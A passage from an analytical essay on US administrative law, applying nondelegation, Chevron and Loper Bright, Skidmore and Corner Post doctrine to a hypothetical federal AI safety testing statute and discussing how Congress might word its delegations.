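Two of Schoenbrod's critics, Richard Stewart and Richard Pierce, objected that courts have no workable way to separate the main choices from the details. Schoenbrod (1987) replies to this objection and to Stewart's claim that detailed statutory commands would make government less responsible.

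If Congress does not set AI safety rules and an agency may not, the decision falls to the developers. California's SB 53 already lets each company set its own danger thresholds, and voters have even less control over a company than over an agency. Critics of delegation can correctly answer that a company's threshold does not coerce anybody, but the people whom a dangerous model might kill have not consented to it either.

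### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that Congress consents to it by passing the statute, and that the President, public comment and the courts then hold the agency to account. They add that an outdated statute also fails voters.

Congress does consent to delegation, since a delegating statute passes through the same two chambers as any other and members know that officials will fill it in. But this consent is much easier to give than to withdraw. Bull points out that if Congress transferred power wholesale, taking it back would require the signature of the President who held it, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

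Congress could consent to an agency's rulemaking for a limited time. Only about 5% of the statutes that Bull examined had an expiry date, and Schmitt wants Congress to reauthorize every federal agency every ten years or close it. But Congress might miss the deadline. It has not comprehensively reauthorized the State Department for more than two decades, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center report attached to Schwartz (2025), in *The Future is Loper Bright*. An AI safety office could close this way without a vote to abolish it. A milder version would end only the power to write new safety rules and leave existing ones in force.

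Mashaw makes the main argument for accountability through the President. Voters elect the President as well as Congress, and the President appoints the people who run agencies, so broad delegation lets a national election change policy without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law. On this view, the changing rules in Gundy's case could be a sign of democracy working. Gorsuch sees them as the result of letting one person make law. The disagreement is about whether rules on private conduct should change with the latest election. The case for stability is strong when prison terms depend on the rule, but weaker when the rule specifies a laboratory test that may be out of date within a year.

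Bull doubts that Presidents have this much control. A White House staff of a few hundred oversees millions of agency employees, its regulatory office reviews only a small share of rules, and career officials can outlast political appointees. The Supreme Court has since given Presidents more control. In June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, says this makes it easier for the public to see who is responsible. But people also choose Presidents and members of Congress based on taxes, war and every other issue, so election results reveal little about how anyone wants AI models tested.

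Senator Schmitt also relies on the President. In a later essay, *Foreword—The Post-Chevron Working Group Report in Action*, he praises agency heads for repealing rules "by the dozen" under presidential direction. Unelected officials use delegated power when they repeal a rule, just as they do when they make one. If the President's control makes a repeal legitimate, it should also add to the legitimacy of a new rule.

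Public comment gives people a say on a specific rule, which elections do not, but it is not a vote. Bull objects that few people know about the process, that fewer can write a persuasive technical comment, and that agencies have usually made up their minds before asking. Caputo describes a recent change to the air quality standard for fine particles, in which revising one number took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. The Environmental Protection Agency had to answer its critics, but few citizens could work out from the preamble why it chose that number. Public comment may work even less well for tests of dangerous biology, because officials would have good reason to keep parts of the tests secret.

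Courts can check that an agency stayed within its statute and gave reasons, which protects the choice Congress made. But federal judges are also unelected, and their review doesn't test whether voters agree with the agency's choices within those limits.

The remaining argument is that leaving a law unchanged can also defeat what voters wanted. If Congress requires tests for every model trained above a certain amount of computation, and developers then find ways to build equally dangerous models with less, the law will no longer do what its supporters intended, even though it was democratically approved. At the oral argument in the case that ended Chevron deference, Justice Elena Kagan said that Congress "can hardly see a week into the future" on AI, according to The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (2025).

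Gorsuch would answer that the Constitution makes lawmaking slow on purpose. That is a good reason to make new burdens hard to impose, but slow lawmaking also preserves old burdens that have stopped doing any good. The case for letting an agency update a law is strongest when the facts have changed but the law's aim has not. When an agency replaces a test that no longer works, it carries out Congress's decision, but if the public has become more willing to accept dangerous models, Congress needs to make a new decision.

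### Measuring a danger and accepting a risk

This suggests a compromise in which experts decide questions of fact and elected lawmakers decide questions of value. The compromise is easiest to examine through two decisions that an AI safety law would need: how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and how much risk of mass death is acceptable.

The measurement looks like a job for experts. They might give one group of novices access to the model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Biologists know which tasks are realistic and statisticians know how many people to include in the trial, and a vote in Congress would not improve either judgment.

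But someone also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of a false alarm about a harmless model. Under that standard, this trial would miss the doubling in success about 60% of the time. If the agency accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, it would miss the doubling only about 30% of the time. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but the agency must judge whether delaying a useful product is worse than possibly letting a dangerous one onto the market. Choosing to test novices also involves more than technical judgment, since the model might help trained biologists much more.

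Deciding how much risk is acceptable seems like a job for Congress. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10 deaths. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. Biologists have no special authority to say which of these risks the public should accept in return for the model's benefits, or whether one catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years.

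Yet a numerical risk limit in the statute might constrain the agency very little. A trial with 100 novices is too small to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, so the agency would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many the model would help to succeed, and how far the disease would spread. If two defensible sets of assumptions produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, the official who chooses between them is in effect deciding how much risk is acceptable.

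Legislators can easily leave this question unanswered, as California's did in SB 53. The law sets numerical thresholds for how large a catastrophe must be but not for how likely, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

The two kinds of choice do not separate cleanly, but the distinction is still useful. Caputo (2025) draws a similar one in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, which addresses a different problem, how much of AI governance people should hand to AI systems. The paper suggests that AI systems, under clear guidance, could do much of the technical work of setting thresholds for when to evaluate a model, while people keep control of critical risk thresholds. It argues by analogy with administrative law and does not test whether the distinction works in practice.

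Congress could also legislate on the value choices involved in technical decisions, such as who bears the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive, whether the agency should use typical or pessimistic assumptions, and whether to treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. None of these choices requires knowledge of biology. The agency could then choose the test and publish how its conclusion would change under other assumptions, so that outsiders could see where it had used judgment.

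### Could Congress write the details itself?

Bull argues that Congress writes vague laws because it is unwilling, rather than unable, to be specific. The major rules in the study date from 2014, under a Democratic President, and 2018, under a Republican. Two law students independently graded the level of detail in the statutory provisions behind those rules. "High" detail meant a measurable standard, such as a limit in parts per million. "Medium" meant a real but unquantified limit, such as "unreasonable risks to public health". "Low" meant almost no limit, such as regulating "in the public interest".

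| What the provision specified | High detail | Medium detail | Low detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 4.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Who or what it covers | 7.9% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| How strict the rule may be | 7.4% | 28.8% | 63.7% |

Bull concludes that if Congress can be reasonably specific a third to a half of the time, it can be specific the rest of the time. This does not follow, because Congress may have been specific where the subject was easy or where members already agreed. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out statutes detailed enough to need no major rule.

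A bigger problem is that "medium" detail may settle little. A law against "unreasonable" AI risk would qualify, but the agency would still decide how many expected deaths are reasonable. Bull considers words like "reasonable" and "feasible" good enough for Gorsuch's standard, but Gorsuch seems less sure. In his *Gundy* dissent, he warns that "feasible" might refer to technology, economics, administration or politics, and that such a word can leave the important policy choices to the agency. By that measure, the figures for high detail matter more, and they are all below 8%.

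Some of the more detailed statutes are good models. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards at the maximum level that is technologically feasible and economically justified. It defined "economically justified" to mean that benefits exceed burdens, and listed factors to weigh, including whether the product would become less useful. An AI statute could give similar directions about safety and delay without naming specific tests.

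Congress can also put too much detail in a statute. One waste law specified the liners and drainage system that landfills must have and how to arrange them. The arrangement proved impractical, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to add to the design, which raised costs. Bull thinks Congress should instead have required a system that prevents leaks posing an unreasonable risk. A statute that named today's best test for dangerous biology would risk the same problem, probably sooner.

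Congress needs less technical knowledge to set an agency's procedures than to write the rules itself, but it often does not set them. In Bull's sample, about a third of the statutes set a deadline for the rule, only 10.8% required the agency to consider a specific kind of data, and 3.6% required it to consult experts.

Writing better statutes also requires staff. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, House committees had 44% fewer staff positions than in 1990, while Senate committees had 2% more. Over the same period, staffing fell by 20% at the Congressional Research Service and 33% at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which both supply Congress with analysis. Congress also defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The GAO partly filled that gap in 2019 with a new science and technology team.

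The attorneys who draft House bills are under particular strain. Between the 2017–2019 Congress and the first session of the 2023–2024 Congress, requests from members rose by 76% while the number of attorneys rose by 24%, so there were about 42% more requests per attorney. The attorneys' average experience fell by 23%.

Congress already writes long, complicated laws on finance and health care, so these numbers don't show that it is incapable of writing a technical one. It could hire specialists, and Bull suggests borrowing more of them from agencies. Schmitt, who wants agencies to have far less power, also calls for investment in congressional staff. In mid-2025, however, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the GAO's funding by half and the Library of Congress's by 10%. The cuts would eliminate more than 1,000 expert positions, according to The Hill's opinion piece. Members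 who want Congress to write the details cannot consistently support cuts like these.

More staff would not help members of Congress agree. The Bipartisan Policy Center's co-chairs, both former senators, say that vague language often makes bipartisan agreement easier. Gorsuch suspects something similar happened in *Gundy*, where Congress seems to have let the Attorney General decide how to treat past offenders because it could not decide itself. Experts could tell Congress what a stricter limit on AI risk would cost, but a majority would still have to agree on a limit.

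Bull's answer to deadlock is to leave the problem to the states. That has happened with frontier AI, and it lets states try different approaches. It works less well for a pathogen, which would spread beyond the state with the weakest law.

Gorsuch mentions that Congress could also commission experts to study a problem and recommend statutory language. An agency could propose a limit on acceptable risk and explain it in a few pages, and Congress could vote on that limit while leaving the tests to the agency. Members would then have to take a position on how much risk to accept, which is the choice where expertise helps least. Because the vote could fail, the statute would need a default limit that applies until Congress approves one.

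## Who decides what a statute means after Loper Bright

However Congress divides the work between itself and an agency, people will disagree about what the statute's words mean. In the imagined testing law, for example, the agency's power over models that only a developer's employees use depends on what "releasing" means. Until 2024, a court would often have accepted the agency's reading of such a word, but now the court has to decide the meaning itself.

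### From Chevron to Loper Bright

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) was a dispute of this kind. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut pollution elsewhere in the plant. Environmentalists argued that each machine was a source. The Supreme Court sided with the EPA and gave courts a two-step test:

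1. The judge uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress settled the precise question. If it did, the judge applies that answer.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge accepts the agency's reading as long as it is a permissible one, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

The Court later justified Chevron deference by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency administers, it wants the agency to fill the gap. The agency could also change its reading of the statute, and could even adopt one that a court had already rejected, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

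The U.S. Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned a federal rule that made some Atlantic herring boats carry observers and pay up to $710 a day for them. The statute allowed regulators to require observers and made certain other fleets pay for them, but it had no payment terms for Atlantic herring boats. Two appeals courts upheld the rule, at least one of them by finding the statute unclear and deferring to the agency's interpretation. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron deference, and six justices voted to overrule it.

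Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." The same section calls for deferential review of an agency's policy choices and factual findings, but not of legal questions. Roberts also rejected the presumption that Congress intends agencies to fill gaps in statutes, because many ambiguities are unintentional and Congress may never have thought about the question. A judge must therefore find the single best reading of the statute and cannot accept any other as permissible.

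Agencies keep some influence over what a statute means. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a court may give an agency's reading as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency over time justify. Lawyers call this Skidmore respect. A reading that the Commerce Department adopted soon after the imagined statute passed and kept ever since might persuade a judge who was otherwise unsure, but one that changed after each election probably would not.

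Congress can also still give an agency the power to decide. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that the agency has discretion, and the court must then respect that. Roberts lists three kinds of wording that can have this effect:

- Words that tell the agency to define a term. For example, operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Commission.
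- Words that let the agency "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme.
- Flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

In all these cases, the court decides where the agency's discretion ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. The nuclear example is an express delegation, which Congress could easily adapt to AI by requiring developers to report any "dangerous capability, as defined by regulations of the Secretary."

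### Justice Kagan's question about AI

In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), the companion case to *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan asks Roman Martinez, a lawyer for the fishing companies, to imagine that Congress passes an AI bill. The bill delegates many decisions explicitly, but it also leaves gaps by accident, because nobody can foresee how the technology will develop. She asks whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill those gaps once the normal techniques of legal interpretation have run out.

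Kagan thought the answer was obvious. She said Congress knows that judges are not competent to decide questions about AI, while agency staff understand the subject, can investigate facts and consult people, and report to an elected President. Martinez replied that Congress has to set the rules for AI and can delegate some policymaking discretion, but that courts must interpret the finished law. Kagan then asked whether Congress could restore Chevron deference by statute. Martinez thought it could not, because that would give agencies core judicial power. The majority based its decision on the APA rather than directly on the Constitution, so it seems to have left that question open.

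Roberts answers the argument that courts should defer to agencies' expertise in general terms. He writes that courts have always interpreted technical statutes, with the help of briefs in which the parties and outside experts explain the subject. An agency's view can be especially informative when it depends on facts within the agency's expertise. If Congress dislikes the result, it can amend the law.

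In dissent, Kagan gave examples of how hard these questions can be. One was whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", which determines how the Food and Drug Administration regulates it. Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident answering this. She also listed the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the subjects on which courts would now play "a commanding role".

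Both sides accept that Congress can openly assign a decision to an agency, but they disagree about gaps that Congress left unintentionally. The ruling therefore causes fewer problems for a future AI statute than for a decades-old consumer protection law that an agency tries to apply to AI, because the new statute's drafters know the rule in advance. They cannot list every question that will arise, but they can let the agency define the terms most likely to be disputed.

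### Which questions still receive deference

A lawsuit over an AI safety rule will usually raise several questions, and *Loper Bright* changed the answer to only some of them.

| Question | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What does the statute mean? | The court, with respect for a persuasive agency view | Does "releasing" a model include giving it only to employees? |
| Is the choice within the agency's discretion? | The court sets the limits, and the agency chooses within them | Can the agency test for manipulation if the statute names only weapons and cyberattacks? |
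| What are the technical facts? | Mostly the agency | Does the model help novices with dangerous laboratory work? |
| Are the agency's reasons adequate? | The agency chooses, and the court checks its explanation | Did the agency consider a cheaper test that commenters proposed? |

Martinez illustrated the limits on agency discretion with a hypothetical statute that lets an agency pick red, blue or green. The agency chooses among those colors, but whether pink counts as red is a legal question for the court.

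The leading case on technical facts is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could be sure of this, since no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that courts should generally defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise. Predicting what a new AI model will enable people to do is a similar judgment.

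The Court returned to this subject a year after *Loper Bright*, in a case about a proposed railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve. An appeals court had ruled that the federal railway regulator should also have considered the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of the line. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court wrote that courts should not "micromanage" an agency's choices about such a study if those choices fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness," as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*.

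*Seven County* is consistent with *Loper Bright* because the justices deferred to the agency on how thorough the study should be but decided for themselves what NEPA requires. Mondaq's *Decision Alert Supreme Court Calls for Judicial Deference to Agencies Factual Findings* likewise concludes that *Loper Bright* did not change the standard for reviewing an agency's factual findings.

The scope of *Seven County* is less clear. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that the decision may have clarified the standards for NEPA cases, modified them or created new ones. NEPA also requires agencies only to study effects, while an AI testing rule would impose costs on private companies, so a judge might examine the evidence for such a rule more closely.

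A court that defers to an agency on facts can still strike down a rule that is poorly reasoned. The government lost *State Farm*, the case about automatic seat belts, because the agency never considered requiring airbags alone. An AI agency could lose for the same reason if it adopted an expensive test and ignored a serious proposal for a cheaper one, even if everything it said about the expensive test was true.

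### Three disputes about AI

Suppose the statute covers any model "trained using more than 10^26 operations." A startup downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower purpose) with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A court would probably accept the agency's count of the operations, because that is a question of fact. But the court would decide for itself whether the startup "trained" a model with all of those operations or only with the ones it added, because that depends on what the statute means. For the same reason, the court would decide whether a large developer that fine-tunes a model it has already tested now has a new frontier model, which it must test again.

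Defining a term and applying it are not always this easy to separate. At the oral argument, Justice Barrett suggested that courts might define "dietary supplement" while the agency decides whether a particular product is one. Martinez largely agreed. If a court held that fine-tuning creates a new model when it changes the model's abilities "substantially", courts might then defer to the agency on whether a particular change was substantial. Kagan's dissent objects that courts often define a word by deciding what it covers. In a 1944 case, for example, the justices deferred to a labor board's view that newsboys were "employees", which Kagan argues was deference about the word's meaning. The majority says such deference was limited to decisions closely tied to facts, and that the Court was inconsistent even about those. Court rulings on these questions would probably be the hardest for an AI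 agency to predict.

A court's definition would also be hard to change. The Loper Bright majority held that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. If a court decided in 2028 that fine-tuning never creates a new model, and developers later found ways to add dangerous abilities with very little fine-tuning, the agency could not reinterpret the statute in response. Congress would have to amend it. But developers would gain some stability. At oral argument, Justice Gorsuch complained that under Chevron deference, successive administrations had repeatedly reversed the rules for broadband internet under the same statute.

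Suppose the agency runs a trial in which 24% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, compared with 10% without it, and concludes that the model has a "dangerous capability". The developer objects that the task was unrealistic and the trial was too small. Those objections concern evidence, so the agency should win if it answered them sensibly. The developer would do better to argue that the statute defines a dangerous capability as one that lets somebody make a pathogen, and that the task covered only one step. The dispute is then about what the statute means, and the agency gets no deference on that question. Since *Loper Bright*, companies that challenge a rule have more reason to frame their objections this way, and agencies have more reason to describe the same dispute as factual.

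Finally, suppose the statute lets the agency order a developer to fix any safeguard that is not "adequate". This is a flexible word, like "appropriate", so a court would probably conclude that Congress left the agency some discretion. In one of Kagan's examples, Congress ordered a "substantial restoration" of natural quiet in the Grand Canyon, and somebody had to decide how many sightseeing flights this allowed. An AI agency might similarly decide that a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests is adequate for one model but not for a more capable one.

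Even flexible wording limits an agency's discretion. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". An AI agency would be wise to consider what a safeguard costs unless the statute forbids it. The wording also has to give the agency a role. If Congress simply required developers to maintain "adequate safeguards" and left enforcement to lawsuits, judges would decide what was adequate.

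### What has happened in court since 2024

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examines 91 lower-court cases from the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Goodwin and Holm wrote it for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation. They counted a case as a win for the agency if the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court rejected the rule for another reason.

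| How the court resolved the issue | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| A precedent from the Chevron era settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Skidmore respect made little visible difference to how often agencies won. Courts chose the best reading in 49 cases and used some part of the Skidmore test in 15 of them. Agencies won eight of those 15 (53%) and 19 of the other 34 (56%). A few courts used the test against the agency, for example because the agency had departed from its past practice.

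The 89% figure does not show how much agencies would gain from better wording, though it seems to confirm that they do well when Congress grants them discretion. A judge who concludes that a statute grants discretion is already close to ruling for the agency. The sample is also small. If these cases were a random sample of a larger set, the overall win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%.

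Goodwin and Holm compare their 57% with win rates above 70% under Chevron deference. The best-known figures come from Barnett and Walker (2017), who studied 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 71% of the time overall. They won 77% when the court applied Chevron deference and 56% when it used the Skidmore test.

Critics of Chevron deference see agencies' lower win rate as good news. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey, one of the lawyers who represented the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, argues that the old doctrine encouraged agencies to exceed their powers, so they should lose more often without it, and notes that they still win more than half the time. He also denies that courts need to find a statute ambiguous before looking for its best reading. This is a fair reading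 of Roberts's opinion, under which judges look for the best reading either way. But Mulvey's main argument needs evidence that the interpretations courts rejected were wrong, which a win rate cannot provide.

Agencies' win rate may not have fallen at all. In *Deference Realities* (2026), Stiglitz collected about 500,000 published decisions by the Supreme Court and federal appeals courts going back to 1875, and used language models to find some 28,000 in which an agency had interpreted a statute. One model summarized each decision, and a second, trained on cases that law students had labeled by hand, used the summaries to classify who won. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60% of cases before 1937, and about the same share both from then until *Chevron* and under *Chevron*. Stiglitz also compared how the same judges voted before and after each change in doctrine, and found no consistent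 link between deference and agencies' success.

If agencies won only about 60% of cases under *Chevron* deference, a 57% win rate is hardly a decline. The two *Chevron*-era figures differ partly because of how the researchers found their cases. Barnett and Walker looked for decisions that cited *Chevron*, but judges have some choice about which precedents to cite, as Stiglitz points out. If judges tended to cite *Chevron* when they agreed with the agency and omit it when they disagreed, the doctrine would appear to help agencies more than it did.

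A steady win rate doesn't prove that deference is irrelevant either, because agencies can adjust to how much deference they expect. Stiglitz models an agency that chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose judges' limits on boldness are spread evenly over the same scale, and each judge upholds any reading below their limit. A reading with boldness x then survives with probability 1 − x. The agency gains x if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its expected gain is x(1 − x). This is highest when x is 0.5, so the agency wins half its cases.

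Now suppose a new doctrine makes every judge accept readings that are 0.2 bolder. If the agency did not react, it would win 70% of its cases. But its expected gain is now x(1.2 − x), which is highest when x is 0.6, so the agency chooses bolder readings and wins only 60%, which halves the doctrine's effect on its win rate.

The same arithmetic shows what might happen when deference ends. Agencies would have to defend the bold readings they had already adopted, with x at 0.6, before judges who no longer deferred to them, and would win 40% of these cases. As agencies became more cautious, their win rate would return to 50%. Goodwin and Holm's cases come from the first 14 months, when agencies were presumably still defending many readings from the Chevron era, so the 57% win rate in those cases may be lower than the eventual rate. The 40% and 50% figures only illustrate the mechanism, and real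 agencies may adapt much more slowly.

Win rates also depend on which judges new Presidents appoint, which statutes Congress passes, and which rules companies choose to challenge. They exclude rules that agencies never propose, so an AI agency could have an excellent record in court because it attempted very little. In FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws*, the administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese predicts that the real effects of *Loper Bright* will appear in more cautious advice from agency lawyers.

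### Writing the delegation

Congress often ends a statute by letting an agency issue "such rules as may be necessary". A clause like this makes it fairly clear that the agency can write rules, but leaves unclear which decisions Congress meant to leave to it. Under Chevron deference, the agency could fill many of these gaps. Since Loper Bright, a challenger can argue that Congress never gave the agency the decision in question, and a court will resolve the doubt without deferring to the agency.

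The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) proposes a standard template. It names the official, states the subject of the regulations, lists at least three matters they must cover, sets an 18-month deadline for final rules and ends the authority after ten years unless Congress renews it. The committee that writes the bill would also publish a list of the rules it expects the bill to authorize. Applied to AI testing, the main clause might read:

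> The Secretary shall issue regulations establishing pre-release tests for frontier models, including, at a minimum, (1) the capabilities that developers must test for; (2) acceptable methods of testing; and (3) the results that require a developer to add safeguards.

A statute that explicitly lets the Secretary choose the tests is much better than one that authorizes "such rules as may be necessary", because a developer could hardly argue that the Secretary had no authority to choose them. An explicit grant would also help under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

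But the clause would not settle the disputes about "releasing" or fine-tuning, because it does not let the Secretary define "frontier model" or "release". The law professor Ellen Goodman told FedScoop that lawmakers will probably want to leave such definitions to agencies as the technology changes, and that courts will interpret the terms if Congress does not delegate them explicitly. Congress could add a definition such as this:

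> "Frontier model" has the meaning the Secretary gives it by regulation. The Secretary may include a model modified after its initial training, but may not include a model trained using fewer than 10^25 operations in total.

The Secretary could then change how the rules treat fine-tuned models without waiting for Congress. The 10^25 floor would give a court a definite boundary to enforce and protect small developers from a Secretary who wanted to regulate everything. But it might become a problem if smaller models turned out to be dangerous. Any bill that delegates AI rules, including the FRONTIER Act, has to choose between a firm limit and room to adapt.

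Some legislatures already write delegations this way. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Montana requires each grant of rulemaking power to explain "what the rules may and may not contain". Stating what the rules may not contain is useful because the foundation's own template sets a minimum for the regulations but no maximum. When the European Union delegates power to amend or supplement a law, that law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The foundation found that no chamber, committee or drafting office in Congress had changed its practice in the two years after *Loper Bright*.

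An express delegation at least requires members of Congress to choose who will decide what a term means, though a template cannot make them agree on the meaning itself.

### Lawsuits years after the rule

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave companies more time to challenge agency rules in court. People generally have six years to bring a claim under the APA. Most appeals courts had counted those years from the date the agency issued its rule, at least for claims that the rule itself was unlawful. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Court held that the six years begin only when the rule first injures the person who sues. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, wanted to challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. Under the old approach, the deadline had passed in 2017.

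An AI safety rule would be especially exposed to late challenges because new companies enter the industry all the time. Suppose the Commerce Department issues a testing rule in 2028 and nobody challenges its definition of "frontier model". A startup founded in 2036 that first has to comply in 2037 could sue as late as 2043. If the statute did not delegate the definition to the agency, a judge would look for the best reading without deferring to the one everyone had followed for 15 years. The agency's long and consistent practice might persuade the judge under *Skidmore*, but it would not be binding.

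A large developer that had missed its own deadline to sue could still benefit by supporting a newer company's lawsuit. If the court set the rule aside for everyone, the large developer would no longer have to comply.

Congress can prevent much of this by writing a shorter deadline into the AI statute. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, challengers generally have 60 days from a rule's publication to sue. A similar limit would let developers and the agency find out early whether a rule was safe from most challenges. But companies founded later would have had no chance to take part in the original lawsuit, which is the unfairness that *Corner Post* was meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise might combine a short deadline with a right to ask the agency to revise the rule, and to sue if it refuses without good reason.

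## How much Congress may delegate, and how clearly it must say so

Even an express delegation can fail in court if judges find that Congress may not grant the power at all (the nondelegation doctrine) or did not grant it clearly enough (the major questions doctrine).

A grant of power can pass one test and fail the other. A law that let the Secretary of Commerce ban any AI model for any reason would be clear, but it would give the Secretary no guidance. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claimed that its old power over unfair business practices let it license AI models, it would be relying on a law that contains real guidance but never mentions licensing them. The consequences also differ. A court that finds a nondelegation violation strikes down the part of the statute that grants the power, while a court that rules against an agency under the major questions doctrine rejects the agency's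 action and leaves the statute in place.

### The intelligible principle

Congress may not give away its legislative power, but it may leave officials some discretion in carrying out a law. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has distinguished the two by asking whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, so that a court can tell whether the agency has followed the law.

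This test is easy to pass. The Court has struck down statutes on nondelegation grounds only twice, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). One statute let the President ban the transport of petroleum products but set no policy on when to do so. The other let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving and expanding the economy. By contrast, the Court has upheld laws directing agencies to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to regulate in the "public interest". In those cases, the justices also looked at the rest of the statute to interpret the phrase.

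The latest major case, the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a program that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for the program, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contributions each quarter as a share of their revenue. In early 2022, the share was 25.2%. The challengers argued that these contributions were taxes, and that Congress could not let an agency raise money through a tax unless Congress itself set a rate, a cap or something similar.

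The Court upheld the program 6–3. Justice Kagan's majority opinion explains why a numerical limit is a poor test of whether Congress has given an agency enough guidance. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would contain a cap but barely limit the agency, while a law without numbers could limit it tightly. This statute required the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the program. Kagan read that word as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, so the FCC could not collect more than the program needed.

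Congress gave the word "sufficient" meaning by specifying whom the program should help and by limiting the subsidies to services that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers. Without those limits, the FCC could have made the program as large as it liked.

The part of the ruling most relevant to AI concerns technological change. The statute describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must update as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency redefine the program at will. Kagan replied that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have made the program obsolete, and that the FCC still had to apply the same criteria to each new service. Congress could write an AI statute the same way, by specifying the dangers that developers must test for and letting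 an agency change the tests.

Kagan's opinion repeats an older rule that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants the agency more power. Congress need say very little when it lets an agency define "country elevators", which store grain, but it must say more when the agency's action will affect the whole economy. This makes sense because a vague word leaves officials many more policy choices when it covers an entire industry. An agency therefore needs little guidance to design a form for reporting AI incidents, but considerably more to decide which models may reach the market.

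Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote in a concurrence that the intelligible principle test is "not toothless" and may have lasted because nobody could agree on a workable alternative. He also thought that the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine had already eased many of the concerns about broad delegation. In his view, the nondelegation doctrine properly has a smaller role in national security and foreign policy.

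Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, wrote in dissent that an agency might have wide leeway in designing a tax stamp, but that Congress must give "far more detailed instructions" for regulating an entire industry, as quoted in *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment. A frontier AI law would regulate an industry, so these three justices would probably be skeptical of it.

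The justices who favor a stricter test do not have a majority. After *Gundy* in 2019, it seemed that at least five justices might replace the intelligible principle test with a stricter one, according to Notice & Comment. Chief Justice Roberts had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, but in *Consumers' Research* he, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined Kagan's opinion. If the Court does tighten the doctrine, Notice & Comment expects it to enforce the rule that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, rather than adopt a new test.

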